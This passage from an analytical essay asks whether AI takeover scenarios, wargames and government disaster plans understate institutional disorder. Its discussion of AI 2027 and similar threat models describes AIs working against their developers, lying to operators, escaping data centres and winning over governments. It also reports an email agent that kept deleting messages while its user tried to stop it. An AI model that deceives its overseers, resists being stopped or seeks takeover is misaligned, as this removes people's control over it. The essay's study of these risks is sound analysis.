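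Most runs end with the development of superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some runs but not others. In some runs the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company takes their power. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. The organisers say the game has informed their thinking about how AI might develop.

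The public description mostly covers what states and AI systems did. Its one clear example of institutional disorder is inattentive governments. Readers cannot tell whether, say, a chief executive and a head of security stopped speaking to each other during one of the runs. The organisers give no figures for how often each ending occurred, so outsiders cannot tell whether the smoother runs ended differently from the chaotic ones.

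The starting point also limits which events can occur. The AI Futures Project begins its game in April 2027 because that is the last moment in its scenario that feels close to a robust prediction, and because it expects governments to consider extreme moves only after that. This is sensible for a game that has to fit into an afternoon, but it means that every run begins after the company has reached its breakthrough and its security has failed. The game therefore excludes a boardroom split that delays the breakthrough by a year, or an employee who notices the theft. In Millennium Challenge, Blue's fleet similarly arrived in the Gulf during a jump in time, so Red had no chance to mine the water along its route.

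A longer-running game called Intelligence Rising also puts players in charge of governments and technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Alexander Saeri, draws on the experience of people who had run 43 sessions over four years. Its findings include some disorder. Players often made international agreements that then proved fragile, company and national interests were hard to align, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically. However, these findings are based on the facilitators' impressions of recurring patterns, which memorable sessions may have influenced more than dull ones.

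These games weaken the claim that threat models leave out disorder, because people who study AI risk have built a method that includes it. The disorder may be lost later, when someone summarizes dozens of messy sessions in a page of general lessons.

### Language models as players

Human players are expensive and hard to schedule, so researchers have tried replacing them with language models. If the models cooperate more smoothly than people do, games could become more orderly without anyone intending it.

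*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly agreed with the humans', although they differed on particular actions. When a model wrote out a team's discussion, the conversation was shallow and kept up what the paper calls a "farcical harmony". Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its decisions.

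Those models are now far out of date, and the result may not hold for their successors, but it does show that a new test should compare teams' discussions as well as their decisions. A simulated team can choose the same action as a human team and still be useless for studying disorder if its discussion lacks the interruptions, sulking and misheard instructions of a human one. Researchers could, for example, count how often a member of each team objects, changes sides or acts without permission.

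### What a game cannot measure

Players are rarely the people who would make the real decisions. Green's students did well despite this, but one of his experiments suggests that amateurs may agree too quickly. Students playing out the nurses' dispute typically finished in 45 minutes to an hour. Two groups of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators, had still not reached an agreement after an hour and a half. Both groups nevertheless picked the real settlement when Green asked what would have happened next. Two groups are too few to prove anything, but a designer who uses novices because they finish on time may be biasing the exercise toward orderly outcomes.

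Time limits affect what kind of disorder can appear in a wargame. A four-hour game is long enough for a misunderstanding or a betrayal, but not for exhaustion after a week without sleep or a grudge built up over three years. A designer can write the grudge into a character's briefing, but has to think of it first. Players also don't have their careers or companies at stake, which may make them more reckless than real officials, or more willing to compromise.

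A small game also leaves out most of the organisation. William Jones warned that free-form games cannot adequately represent all the staff work in a real national crisis, and that they rarely cover a crisis from start to finish. When a player orders a system to be shut down, the shutdown normally just happens. In a real company, the order would pass through people who might be asleep, disagree, or shut down the wrong system. Messages are also less likely to get lost among ten people at a table than among a thousand employees.

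A game can show that something is possible without showing how likely it is. Suppose a certain kind of feud would break out in 5 per cent of sessions. The probability that it never appears in 30 sessions is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent, so its absence is weak evidence that it is rare. If it appears in three of the 30 sessions, the observed rate is 10 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 27 per cent. That interval covers only the feud's rate in further sessions of the same game. The sessions share a starting point, a rulebook and often the same facilitators, so running a thousand more would give a precise estimate of the feud's rate in the game, which might still be far from its rate among real companies and governments.

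## What published scenarios include and leave out

A written scenario has none of the practical limits of a wargame. Its writer can put the defence minister in hospital or have two executives stop speaking to each other without having to change a schedule or restart a computer. Someone first has to show that such events are rare in published scenarios. If they are, the reason must lie in what writers think of, what they choose to keep and what they expect readers to accept.

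### Counts from other fields

No large survey of scenarios seems to have counted feuds, blunders or confused lines of authority. The closest thing is a count of discontinuities, which are sudden breaks with a trend, such as an oil embargo or the fall of a government. In *The Future Shocks* (2005), van Notten, Sleegers and van Asselt reviewed existing scenario studies and found that only about half contained any discontinuity, even though scenario planners have long recommended their method as a way to prepare for surprises. This doesn't show that the studies made institutions too orderly, because a badly run government can go a decade without a discontinuity.

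Researchers who estimate future warming and its costs often start from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five accounts of how the world might develop up to 2100. Each has a written story and a set of projections for population, education and economic growth. In the third story, "regional rivalry", nationalism revives and regional conflicts make governments turn inward. Yet Buhaug and Vestby (2019) pointed out in *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* that the growth projections leave out armed conflict, and argued that they are therefore too optimistic about poor and unstable countries.

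In *The 'Conflict Trap' Reduces Economic Growth in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, Petrova and colleagues (2023) added the missing conflict to these scenarios. They simulated war and growth together, because war makes a country poorer and poverty makes war more likely. This lowered projected growth. As a hypothetical example, an economy that grows by 4 per cent a year for 30 years ends up 3.2 times as large. If war makes it shrink by 1 per cent a year for ten of those years, it ends up only twice as large, 39 per cent below the projection.

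The climate case supports the claim that projections leave out disorder, but not the claim that people leave it out because it seems unrealistic. Conflict was considered believable enough to be the basis of the "regional rivalry" story. It disappeared when economists turned the story into numbers using growth models that did not include war.

### Disorder in four AI scenarios

There are so few detailed AI scenarios that a reader can go through them one by one. *AI 2027* is among the longest. *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two gradual catastrophes. In one, society gets better at pursuing whatever it can measure, such as a low number of reported crimes, and loses sight of what it wanted, such as safety. In the other, AI systems that seek influence spread through the economy until a crisis sets off a chain of failures.

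Marius Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) describes his median scenario for how AI would cause a catastrophe, if it did. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, but he wrote the post in a personal capacity. The fourth text is *It's 2030 and we fucked up how did it happen*, a July 2026 essay by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI. Barak was also giving his own opinions.

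The table looks for five kinds of disorder:

- Rivalry means that people in the same company, government or committee work against each other.
- A leadership crisis is an attempt to remove a leader, or uncertainty about who is in charge.
- A blunder is an avoidable mistake that defeats the purpose of whoever makes it.
- Contradictory acts are reversals by one government, or clashes between its branches.
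- Improvisation is unplanned action during a crisis.

"Event" means the text describes a particular occurrence, and "general" means it mentions only a condition or tendency. Mistakes by AI systems don't count. The coding rule is original to this table, and no second reader has checked the results.

| Scenario | Rivalry | Leadership crisis | Blunders | Contradictory government acts | Improvisation |
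|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Event: safety team opposes executives | Event: White House considers replacing the chief executive | Event: China's leaders pick a safety method out of wishful thinking | Event: Congress subpoenas officials over a project the White House backs | Event: a whistleblower leaks a memo |
| *What Failure Looks Like* | None | None | None | None | General: ad hoc restrictions |
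| *Catastrophe through Chaos* | None | General: companies and the military each half in control | None | None | General: hurried decisions without plans |
| *It's 2030 and we fucked up how did it happen* | None | None | None | General: swings between deploying AI and restricting it | Event: a panicked government restricts new models |

*AI 2027* has an event in every column, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the hypothesis. But it is much longer than the other three scenarios, so it had more room for such events. An entry also shows only that a type of event happens at least once. The leadership crisis takes up one sentence, in which the White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts and backs off after the staff protest. By comparison, OpenAI went through two interim chief executives in the five days before Sam Altman's return.

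When something goes wrong in *AI 2027*, the people involved usually have a good reason for what they did. Executives keep using an AI called Agent-4, despite signs that it is working against them, because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The company fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety, because they might become whistleblowers. Clymer (2025), in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, explains a similar failure in much the same way. Concerns about an AI called U3 lead to little action because commercial and geopolitical competition is so intense.

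Random disorder is much harder to find in *AI 2027*. No illness or missed flight changes a decision, and no warning goes to the wrong address. When China steals an AI model, a monitoring system detects the transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. The researchers' warning about Agent-4 also reaches the executives and then a joint committee of company and government representatives. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

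We would expect this selection from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which participants found an added detail more believable when it explained something. But the selection doesn't prove that the writers were filtering for plausibility, because a writer with limited space also has little reason to include a missed flight that changes nothing.

The hopeful ending relies on more order than the bad one. To keep America's lead, the president has to fold five rival AI companies into one project. A note to an earlier chapter says that taking over their data centres would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted. In the hopeful ending, the chief executives don't sue, accept token payments for their computing power, and join the project's new leadership. The scenario therefore acknowledges the disorderly version but uses the orderly one where the plot depends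 on it. The new leaders have big egos and plenty of conflicts, and a few fantasise about taking over the world, but none of them tries.

In Hobbhahn's story, the chaos is almost entirely between organisations, and no two colleagues quarrel. He compares the atmosphere to the Cold War combined with the start of the First World War. Companies and the military share control without knowing who is responsible for what, nobody has a plan for superintelligence, and everyone blames someone else for the race to build it. Yet every company understands its own incentives, and Hobbhahn stresses that each actor's behaviour is plausible given the pressure it is under, though a more lenient coder might call the companies' weak security a blunder. Bendor and Hammond similarly argued that governments can be confused without anyone in them being incompetent.

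After reviewing misuse of AI, loss of control over it, concentration of power and a shift toward authoritarian countries, Barak adds a catch-all category for disorder, a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems combine. He guesses that if things went badly, they would go this way. He therefore gives the catch-all the most weight, unlike the students and mechanics who looked at incomplete fault trees and gave theirs too little.

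His example of a hot mess is one paragraph long. Job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use AI in an attack. The American government panics and blocks the general release of all new models, so only the companies' own researchers and the national security agencies can use them. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. No individual appears in the story, and no part of the government disagrees with another.

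Barak also wrote the comparison that praised the "plausible" institutions of *AI 2027*. He thinks that scenario is less likely than he might once have thought, and that a mess is more likely than any of the specific disasters he lists. These views are consistent, because the most believable single story can be much less likely than all the messy ones together. But he can offer the least detail about the kind of disaster he considers most likely.

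### The charge of too much competence

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026; "ASI" means artificial superintelligence) argues that most well-known stories of AI takeover assume a fairly competent humanity, and names *AI 2027*, Clymer's scenario and three others as examples. Because the defenders in these stories function reasonably well, the AI has to be brilliant to beat them. The paper calls for stories about an AI only slightly better than people at the relevant tasks, in a civilisation that handles new technology badly.

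The post lists events that such stories might contain. A minister could phone a company and order it to switch off its safety filter because the filter is hurting industry. A company could refuse to use a safety technique that raises its costs by 2 per cent. People could openly help a hostile AI because they find it exciting or profitable, so the AI wouldn't need to trick them into helping. Politicians could make arbitrary decisions that don't cause a disaster but get in the way of people trying to prevent one.

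The evidence comes from real mistakes. At OpenAI, a programming error once reversed the signal used to teach a language model which answers were good. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible, and the team was asleep until training finished. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her email. It began deleting messages and continued despite her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer. The author writes that these events "sound extremely dumb" but happened anyway.

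These examples show that silly failures occur, but they can't show what share of failures are silly, because the author chose them for being silly. None was a catastrophe. The author also concedes that the competent scenarios may well be more realistic than the extremely incompetent ones, and asks only that people stop neglecting the incompetent ones.

In a passage very close to the hypothesis about plausibility, the author admits that work on such scenarios looks "a bit unserious", and worries that nobody will study a real danger "because it seemed ridiculous". The post's nearest existing example is *Survival without Dignity*, a comedy in which humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI through absurd compromises, strange cultural changes and extreme luck. If the most disorderly AI scenario is a comedy, that may be because readers accept things in a joke that they would reject in a forecast,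 or because only a comic writer wanted to tell that story.

### Where Harms expected more chaos

In an essay for MIRI, Max Harms went through *AI 2027* month by month and said where he disagreed, which makes his criticism easier to test than a complaint about scenarios in general. He expected the world to be "more crazy", meaning both more chaotic and less sane.

One disagreement was about the president, who in the scenario listens to technology leaders warning him not to kill the goose that lays the golden eggs, and decides against nationalising the leading company. Harms found this too sane and predictable for Donald Trump. He had no idea what Trump would do, thought it plausible that he would do nothing, and didn't believe AI would be Trump's second-highest priority by February 2027.

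Harms also expected secrets to be harder to keep than they are in the scenario, where the company confines its best model to an inner circle and government wiretaps catch the last Chinese spy in August 2027. Harms thought that employees and chief executives would talk about their successes because they love to, and that every major Western company would still have several spies.

He imagined that people in the summer of 2027 would agree much less about what AI could do. Small AI agents would be loose on the internet, earning money by flattering people or begging. More capable ones would lie to their operators and try to escape from their data centres, and only alignment researchers would care. China might already be blockading Taiwan. Governments would talk a lot about cooperating, but the talks would fail "for stupid human reasons".

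Harms was more critical of the hopeful ending. He expected both countries to cheat on any agreement to slow down, and he expected opponents of a pause to take AI models abroad and start again there. In the scenario, the committee that controls the most powerful AI lets both sides in the 2028 election use it on roughly equal terms. Harms thought this was wishful, and predicted that Trump would run for a third term and cause a political split that would end the cooperation.

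Nearly all of this extra disorder is in public opinion, national politics or relations between countries. Harms doesn't add a feud between two executives or a warning that gets lost. The closest he comes is predicting that employees' loyalty to their companies and bosses would make the companies hard to merge. He praises the scenario's detailed account of power struggles inside the merged project, and calls its description of managers ignoring a growing pile of urgent memos "spot-on". He expects AI companies to be more competent at public relations than the scenario's deeply unpopular OpenBrain.

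Two critics who find *AI 2027* too orderly want different changes. Harms mainly wants a more turbulent world around the company, while the low-competence post focuses more on stupid decisions by the people responsible for safety.

### How competent the defenders are

According to a commenter on *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Kokotajlo does not regard *AI 2027* as a scenario with a competent American government. The scenario's text supports this. Slow procurement delays the Pentagon's use of AI. New security requirements arrive too late to prevent the theft of the model. Officials consider a rogue AI unlikely and worry mainly that it might join forces with a foreign enemy. When China later offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, the AI company's leaders tell the president they see no reason to stop when they are winning, and he agrees.

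An appendix to *AI 2027* answers the charge that its AI has to be brilliant because the humans opposing it are competent. Agent-5, the AI that wins over the government, is better at politics than any human. But according to the appendix, the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good as "a typical corporate lobbyist", because important people already want to believe they can trust it, and they have China, the voters and the opposition party to worry about. In that part of the story, at least, an AI with ordinary political skill could win.

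*AI 2027* already includes some of the failures on the low-competence list. Managers ignore early warnings, and the security team mostly can't introduce measures that would slow down research. It leaves out others, such as a minister who orders a company to switch off its safety measures. Another commenter made a more careful version of the complaint, agreeing that many scenarios assume incompetence, "just not enough of it". That is a claim about quantity, but neither the post nor its commenters count the mistakes organisations make in real emergencies.

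Threat models that don't tell one long story can give disorder more space. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside divide the dangers into four groups: malicious use, competitive races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The chapter on organisational risks opens with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and includes the OpenAI error described in the low-competence post. The chapter argues that accidents in complex systems are hard to avoid even when nobody means any harm, so a company needs staff who question its decisions and several layers of protection that don't all fail at once.

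This is a strong counterexample to any claim that AI researchers have overlooked institutional disorder, but weaker evidence about how they picture a crisis. A chapter on safety culture can warn that people may ignore a problem without specifying which people, on which day, or what their colleagues do next. A scenario writer has to specify these details, and a quarrel or a missed message can then start to look contrived.

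### Why writers leave things out

Writers seldom explain what they cut from a scenario, but the *AI 2027* team has said a good deal about its choices. The clearest example is superpersuasion, an AI's ability to persuade people better than any human could. Scott Alexander, a co-author, recalls in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that the team debated whether to include it, since "people get really worked up about it" and it made little difference to the outcome. They eventually made a weak prediction that it was possible.

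*AI 2027* leaves out the strongest version of AI persuasion, in which an AI could convince anybody of anything. Its appendix gives two reasons. Such claims "naturally engender skepticism", and it was uncertain whether even a superintelligence could do it. The first reason is a plausibility filter and the second is a doubt about probability. Since both were reasons to leave the ability out, nobody can tell whether the first would have been enough alone. The omission also concerns a power of the AI, not a failing of an institution.

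Eli Lifland said on AXRP that surprises give critics ammunition, which applies to institutional upheavals as much as to any other strange event. His remark is the closest thing to an admission that the hypothesis is right, although he didn't say that the team had cut a particular feud or blunder for that reason.

In the same interview, he describes a case where the demand for realism had the opposite effect and ruled out a story for being too orderly. The team spent a while trying to write a better hopeful ending, in which humanity would survive even if making AI safe took much longer than a few months. They couldn't come up with one that seemed realistic, because it required too much cooperation between countries. A plausibility test excludes whatever the person applying it finds hard to believe, and people who are pessimistic about governments may find a competent response harder to believe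 than a chaotic one.

*AI 2027* openly leaves out some events to keep the story simple. A note explains that its company would really release new models more often, and that the story skips the minor ones "for brevity". Routine product releases are orderly events, so they weren't cut because disorder seemed unrealistic. Adding a boardroom coup halfway through would presumably have taken as much work as changing the scenario's dates, since every later chapter would have to account for it.

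Hobbhahn calls his scenario "unsatisfying" because he can't point to one thing that goes wrong or tell the exact story of the catastrophe, which also makes it unclear what anyone should work on. A writer who wants to recommend a policy has a practical reason to prefer a story with one main cause.

The low-competence post suggests another motive, that writers grant humanity some competence in order to persuade sceptics. A reader who thinks sensible people would stop a dangerous AI will take the danger more seriously if the AI in the story defeats sensible people rather than fools. This is a good way to argue, and it would remove disorder from scenarios even if writers and readers found disorder entirely believable. But it is the critic's guess about other people's intentions. When Lifland talks about winning over readers, he says the team added the hopeful ending partly so that people wouldn't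 think the team was more confident of disaster than it was.

The effect of tact on these scenarios is harder to assess. *AI 2027* calls its leading American company OpenBrain and its Chinese one DeepCent, and says this is to avoid singling out any real company. It also refers to political leaders only by their titles. Invented names give a writer more freedom to describe a company's quarrels, and OpenBrain has plenty, including the leak, the staff protests and the plots that nobody carries out. Using only a title gives less freedom to describe a president, because every reader knows who is in office. The president in the story is used to people flattering and then betraying him, and he worries that AI systems could be doing the same, but he mostly listens to his advisers and makes a decision.

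Either tact or experience could explain that difference. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Jervis suggested that people see more disorder in their own organisation than in others, so a former White House official might have described an orderly company and a chaotic cabinet.

Some scenarios are orderly on purpose. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation, not a prediction, and is "deliberately a bit optimistic about the choices made by the government". It assumes that the government follows the group's advice. That is reasonable in a proposal, as long as nobody treats it as an estimate of how governments behave.

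A rule for judging scenarios can also unintentionally exclude disorder. On the blog of the AI Futures Project, a reader objected to testing whether the world in a scenario is in equilibrium, which presumably means that nobody in it could do better by acting differently. The reader thought the test failed for leaders who act on ego or whim. In the reader's example, Xi Jinping insults Trump on national television over his handling of AI, which changes neither country's interests but might change American policy a great deal. A writer who applied the test strictly would have to cut both the insult and the reaction, however likely she thought they were.

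## Disaster plans compared with the disasters that followed

Governments have planned for many disasters that later happened, and official inquiries have described some of what followed almost minute by minute. If planners picture institutions as too orderly, they should usually predict the physical threat, such as the depth of a flood, better than they predict what the responsible institutions will do. Comparing plans with events in three American cases gives mixed evidence for this.

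### The hijacking protocol of 2001

In September 2001 NORAD and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs civilian air traffic control, had agreed on a procedure for hijackings. The pilot would report the hijacking by radio or with a special code. Controllers would pass the report up to FAA headquarters, where a coordinator would ask the Pentagon's command centre for help, and the command centre would seek approval from the defence secretary's office. NORAD would then send an order down its chain of command to a fighter base. The fighters would follow the airliner discreetly from five miles behind.

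*Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement, identifies three assumptions behind this procedure: that the hijacked plane would be easy to identify and would not try to disappear, that there would be time to go through both chains of command, and that the hijackers would not be on a suicide mission. All three were false on 11 September, and the staff call the protocol "unsuited in every respect" for what happened. Five months earlier, military planners had rejected an exercise about a similar attack.

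The assumption about time depended on people passing messages on promptly. The first warning reached the military quickly only because controllers in Boston ignored the procedure and phoned NORAD's north-eastern sector directly. The person who answered asked whether this was real or an exercise. The regional commander told the sector to launch its fighters and get permission later. The military had nine minutes' notice before the first plane hit the World Trade Center, more than it had for any of the other three planes.

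Messages sent through the proper channels were less effective. A manager in New York tried to report a second hijacking, but the regional managers were discussing a hijacked plane and refused to be disturbed. Later, as United Airlines Flight 93 headed for Washington, the FAA's command centre asked headquarters whether to request fighters. The person at headquarters didn't know and said everybody had just left the room, and nobody at headquarters ever requested the fighters.

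Improvisation had mixed results. Ben Sliney, an FAA operations manager, ordered every airborne plane in the country to land, which nobody had done before, and about 4,500 landed safely. But someone at the FAA reported that the first hijacked plane, which had already crashed, was still flying toward Washington. Fighters from Langley in Virginia took off to meet it, but a generic flight plan helped send them east over the ocean, and they were about 150 miles from the Pentagon when another airliner hit it.

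Vice President Dick Cheney then authorised fighters to shoot down hijacked airliners. Officers at the north-eastern sector didn't pass the order to their pilots, because they were unsure what the pilots should do with it. Cheney told the defence secretary that the pilots had the order and that he understood they had already shot down a couple of planes. Other fighters had taken off from Andrews Air Force Base at the request of the Secret Service, outside the military chain of command. Some of their pilots had permission to fire at their own discretion. Neither Cheney nor the president knew about these fighters. At around 10:30 Cheney authorised an attack on another incoming aircraft, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

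That sequence of events might seem implausible in a novel. But the case is weak evidence that planners understand threats better than they understand institutions, because these planners were wrong about both. Much of the confusion also came from surprise, and the same people might have coped well with the kind of hijacking they expected.

The episode reveals more about how disorder disappears from the record afterwards. NORAD officials testified in 2003 that the Langley fighters had taken off in response to a real hijacking. Tapes and logs showed that they had been chasing a plane that no longer existed. The 9/11 Commission staff write that the false account made the launch look like "a logical response to an actual hijacked aircraft". Krasner suspected that officials exaggerate confusion to escape blame, but these officials left it out. If nobody had checked the tapes, later planners would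 have studied an account that was more orderly than the events.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, about 300 officials spent eight days in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, planning for a fictional hurricane called Pam. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise, and the company IEM ran it. Hurricane Katrina struck thirteen months later, on 29 August 2005. *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal, 2006) compared the exercise with Katrina for a Senate committee.

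| | Projected for Pam | Reported after Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Flooding in New Orleans | 10–20 feet | Up to 20 feet in some areas |
| People in public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| People in Louisiana without electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Buildings destroyed | 233,986 | 250,000 homes |
| Debris | 12.5 million tons | 22 million tons in Louisiana |
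| Share of people who left before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| Deaths | Over 60,000 | About 1,100 in Louisiana, with over 3,000 missing |

As president of IEM, Madhu Beriwal had an interest in showing that its projections were good, but most of them were. The largest errors are in the last two rows. Later counts put the storm's total death toll below 2,000. Both of these projections were too pessimistic, because the planners expected far fewer people to leave than did. They also expected disruption, assuming that 97 per cent of communications would fail and that many emergency workers would be unable to work.

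They had done little, however, to work out how the authorities would deal with each other. Beriwal lists command and control among the subjects postponed to later workshops, which had not taken place when Katrina struck. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter in the Senate committee's report on Katrina, FEMA found the original proposal too expensive, so state officials cut pre-storm evacuation and five other subjects. They chose to drop evacuation because other studies and plans already covered it. The organisers later postponed a follow-up session because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel. On this evidence, a shortage of money and time explains why Pam left out institutional disorder, whether or not anyone found it implausible.

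*A Failure of Initiative*, the House Select Committee's report on Hurricane Katrina, found that forecasters gave adequate warning 56 hours before landfall, but that Governor Kathleen Blanco of Louisiana and Mayor Ray Nagin of New Orleans delayed a mandatory evacuation of the city until 19 hours before. More than 70,000 people remained, and many took shelter in the Superdome stadium. National Guard officers there thought the police were in charge, while the senior police officer thought the Guard was. A FEMA official who arrived two days after the storm found "nobody in charge, and no unified command".

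Another FEMA official, Phil Parr, worked through most of a night with the Guard on a plan to evacuate the stadium by helicopter. Blanco had asked for help from the regular army. The head of the Louisiana Guard told his officers to stop planning, because an army general would take over. Parr thought this delayed the evacuation by 24 hours.

State and federal leaders blamed each other. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, called Louisiana "dysfunctional" and complained that he couldn't tell who was running its emergency centre. Jeff Smith, the state official running it, replied that this was "just plain bull" and gave the committee a photograph of himself there with FEMA's own coordinator. Smith counted three separate federal commands, and the committee found ample evidence that the federal side was divided. Blanco rejected federal attempts to put the National Guard and regular troops under one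 command.

A reviewer would probably find some of the smaller details implausible. FEMA had a mobile command centre called Red October, with about 30 workstations, but its trailer was too large to get into the flooded city. In the two days after landfall, a consultant's employee taught the state's emergency staff the standard command system. Celebrities and politicians visited the emergency centre with camera crews while about 200 people worked in a room meant for 50.

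The Select Committee concludes that officials seemed to be "waiting for the disaster that fit their plans". The criticism is odd because the disaster did fit the Pam exercise, at least physically. The flooding directly caused some of the disorder by knocking out the city's emergency centre and the police headquarters, but it doesn't explain why two groups of officers in the same stadium disagreed about who was in charge.

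A different national exercise, TOPOFF 3, had already revealed confusion in April 2005 over the roles of two senior federal officials. One represented the homeland security secretary, and the other coordinated FEMA's response. During Katrina the first official began directing operations that the second was supposed to direct, and the government eventually gave both jobs to the same person.

### Pandemic exercises and COVID-19

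In 2017 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the SPARS scenario. NACCHO's *Exercise Resources Released for Pandemic Medical Countermeasure Risk Communications* summarises the plot, in which a coronavirus spreads through the United States and more than 40 other countries over three years. COVID-19 was also caused by a coronavirus, and the World Health Organization's declared emergency lasted a little over three years, but the disease reached almost every country.

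Brunson, Chandler and colleagues (2020) say they built the story in *The SPARS Pandemic 2025–2028* by choosing a period, identifying the most important uncertainties, and then writing a plot that covered both the emergency and the recovery. The intended users were people who inform the public about drugs and vaccines, so the plot gives them rumours to answer and messages to keep consistent. It covers the disorder they would have to handle, and a struggle over who runs the government's response would have been a distraction.

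The other exercise, Crimson Contagion, directly tested the government's response. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran it from January to August 2019 with more than a dozen federal agencies, several states and some hospitals. In the scenario, tourists spread a new influenza from China, and planners expect 110 million Americans to fall ill. HuffPost, summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the exercise exposed muddled leadership roles, shortages of money and supplies, and inconsistent responses by cities and states. According to the Times, federal agencies competed over who was in charge.

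This exercise is a clear counterexample to the claim that planners leave out institutional disorder. It was arguably more accurate about the institutions than about the disease, since its designers chose influenza and the real virus was a coronavirus. As in a good wargame, the officials' confusion was unscripted. It arose because they represented their real departments and were unsure what powers they had.

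The confusion returned in 2020. The health secretary led the White House task force on the virus until late February, when President Donald Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge. In March, FEMA took over federal response operations. FEMA reports that it used existing structures "in non-typical ways" and set up new task forces, while coordinating with HHS and the White House. That flexibility may have helped, but it also meant the government was still working out who should do what after the virus had arrived.

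The failure was therefore in not acting on the finding. There was little time to act, since HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* is dated October 2019 and its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* is dated January 2020, the month in which the United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19. White House officials told the Times that the exercise had led to an executive order on flu vaccines. But TOPOFF 3 had revealed a version of the confusion over who leads a federal response 14 years before Crimson Contagion. Adding such confusion to a threat model can make the estimate of danger more accurate, but an organisation that already knows about its confusion may do nothing about it.

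The Global Health Security Index rated American preparedness more favourably. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins centre published it in October 2019 with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They used public information to score 195 countries on areas including laboratories, emergency plans and health care. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 points out of 100, but more than a million Americans later died of COVID-19.

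The index was not meant to forecast how leaders would behave, and a country could earn points for having a plan whether or not its officials would follow it. It rated no country as fully prepared and ranked the United States 175th for access to health care. In a study of 177 countries published in *The Lancet* in 2022, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found that preparedness scores had little relation to infection rates, while countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. But a 2023 study by Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, after allowing for unreported deaths and the age of each population. The index therefore seems to have measured something useful while being badly misleading about the country it ranked first.

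### Plans written to reassure

On 26 February 2020 Trump held up a chart of the index's ranking at a press conference to show that the country was ready. The sociologist Lee Clarke describes this kind of use in *Mission Improbable* (1999), his book about "fantasy documents", which are plans for disasters that nobody has enough experience to control. Such plans do little to guide action, but they persuade the public, regulators and sometimes the planners themselves that someone is in control. Clarke's examples include plans for cleaning up a huge oil spill in Alaska and for protecting civilians in a nuclear war.

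His idea competes with the plausibility explanation. A planner may know that agencies will fight over who is in charge, but leave this out because admitting it would defeat the purpose of the plan. The New Orleans emergency plan promised to "utilize all available resources to quickly and safely evacuate threatened areas". In July 2005 the city's own emergency chief told a Pam workshop that the city didn't have enough qualified bus drivers for a large evacuation after landfall. He evidently found the problem believable, but the promise stayed in the plan.

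Pam doesn't fit Clarke's idea so well. A forecast of 60,000 deaths isn't reassuring, and many participants thought the draft plans were detailed enough to use. Parts of the draft fit better. House Select Committee investigators found diagrams showing where to put pallets, traffic cones and rubbish bins at supply points, but no list of the hospitals and airports that responders would use.

Comparing confidential plans with public ones would help distinguish the two explanations. If planners omit disorder to reassure outsiders, confidential plans should contain much more of it than public ones, but the difference should be smaller if planners omit it because they find it hard to believe. HHS marked its frank draft on Crimson Contagion "for official use only", which fits Clarke's explanation, although governments also restrict many routine documents. The same comparison would be useful for AI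 companies, which publish safety frameworks partly to satisfy regulators and presumably keep more candid assessments private.

In one of Clarke's cases, both explanations may be right. The owner of the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island needed an emergency plan to get an operating licence, but the county government refused to take part because it thought a safe evacuation was impossible. The company argued that local officials would help in a real accident whatever they said beforehand. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule that let it presume officials would do their best and generally follow the company's plan. Lawyers called this the "realism" argument, and it has some merit, since few officials would stand aside during a nuclear accident. But willing officials who have never rehearsed a plan can still carry it out badly, and the rule let a regulator assume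 that an open dispute over authority would go away in a crisis. The assumption was never tested at Shoreham because the plant never went into commercial operation.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Like Jervis's examples, these three cases can't show how often the mistake happens, since Congress rarely investigates an emergency in which everyone knew who was in charge. They all come from one country, and they are not independent, because FEMA and the Department of Defense appear in more than one of them.

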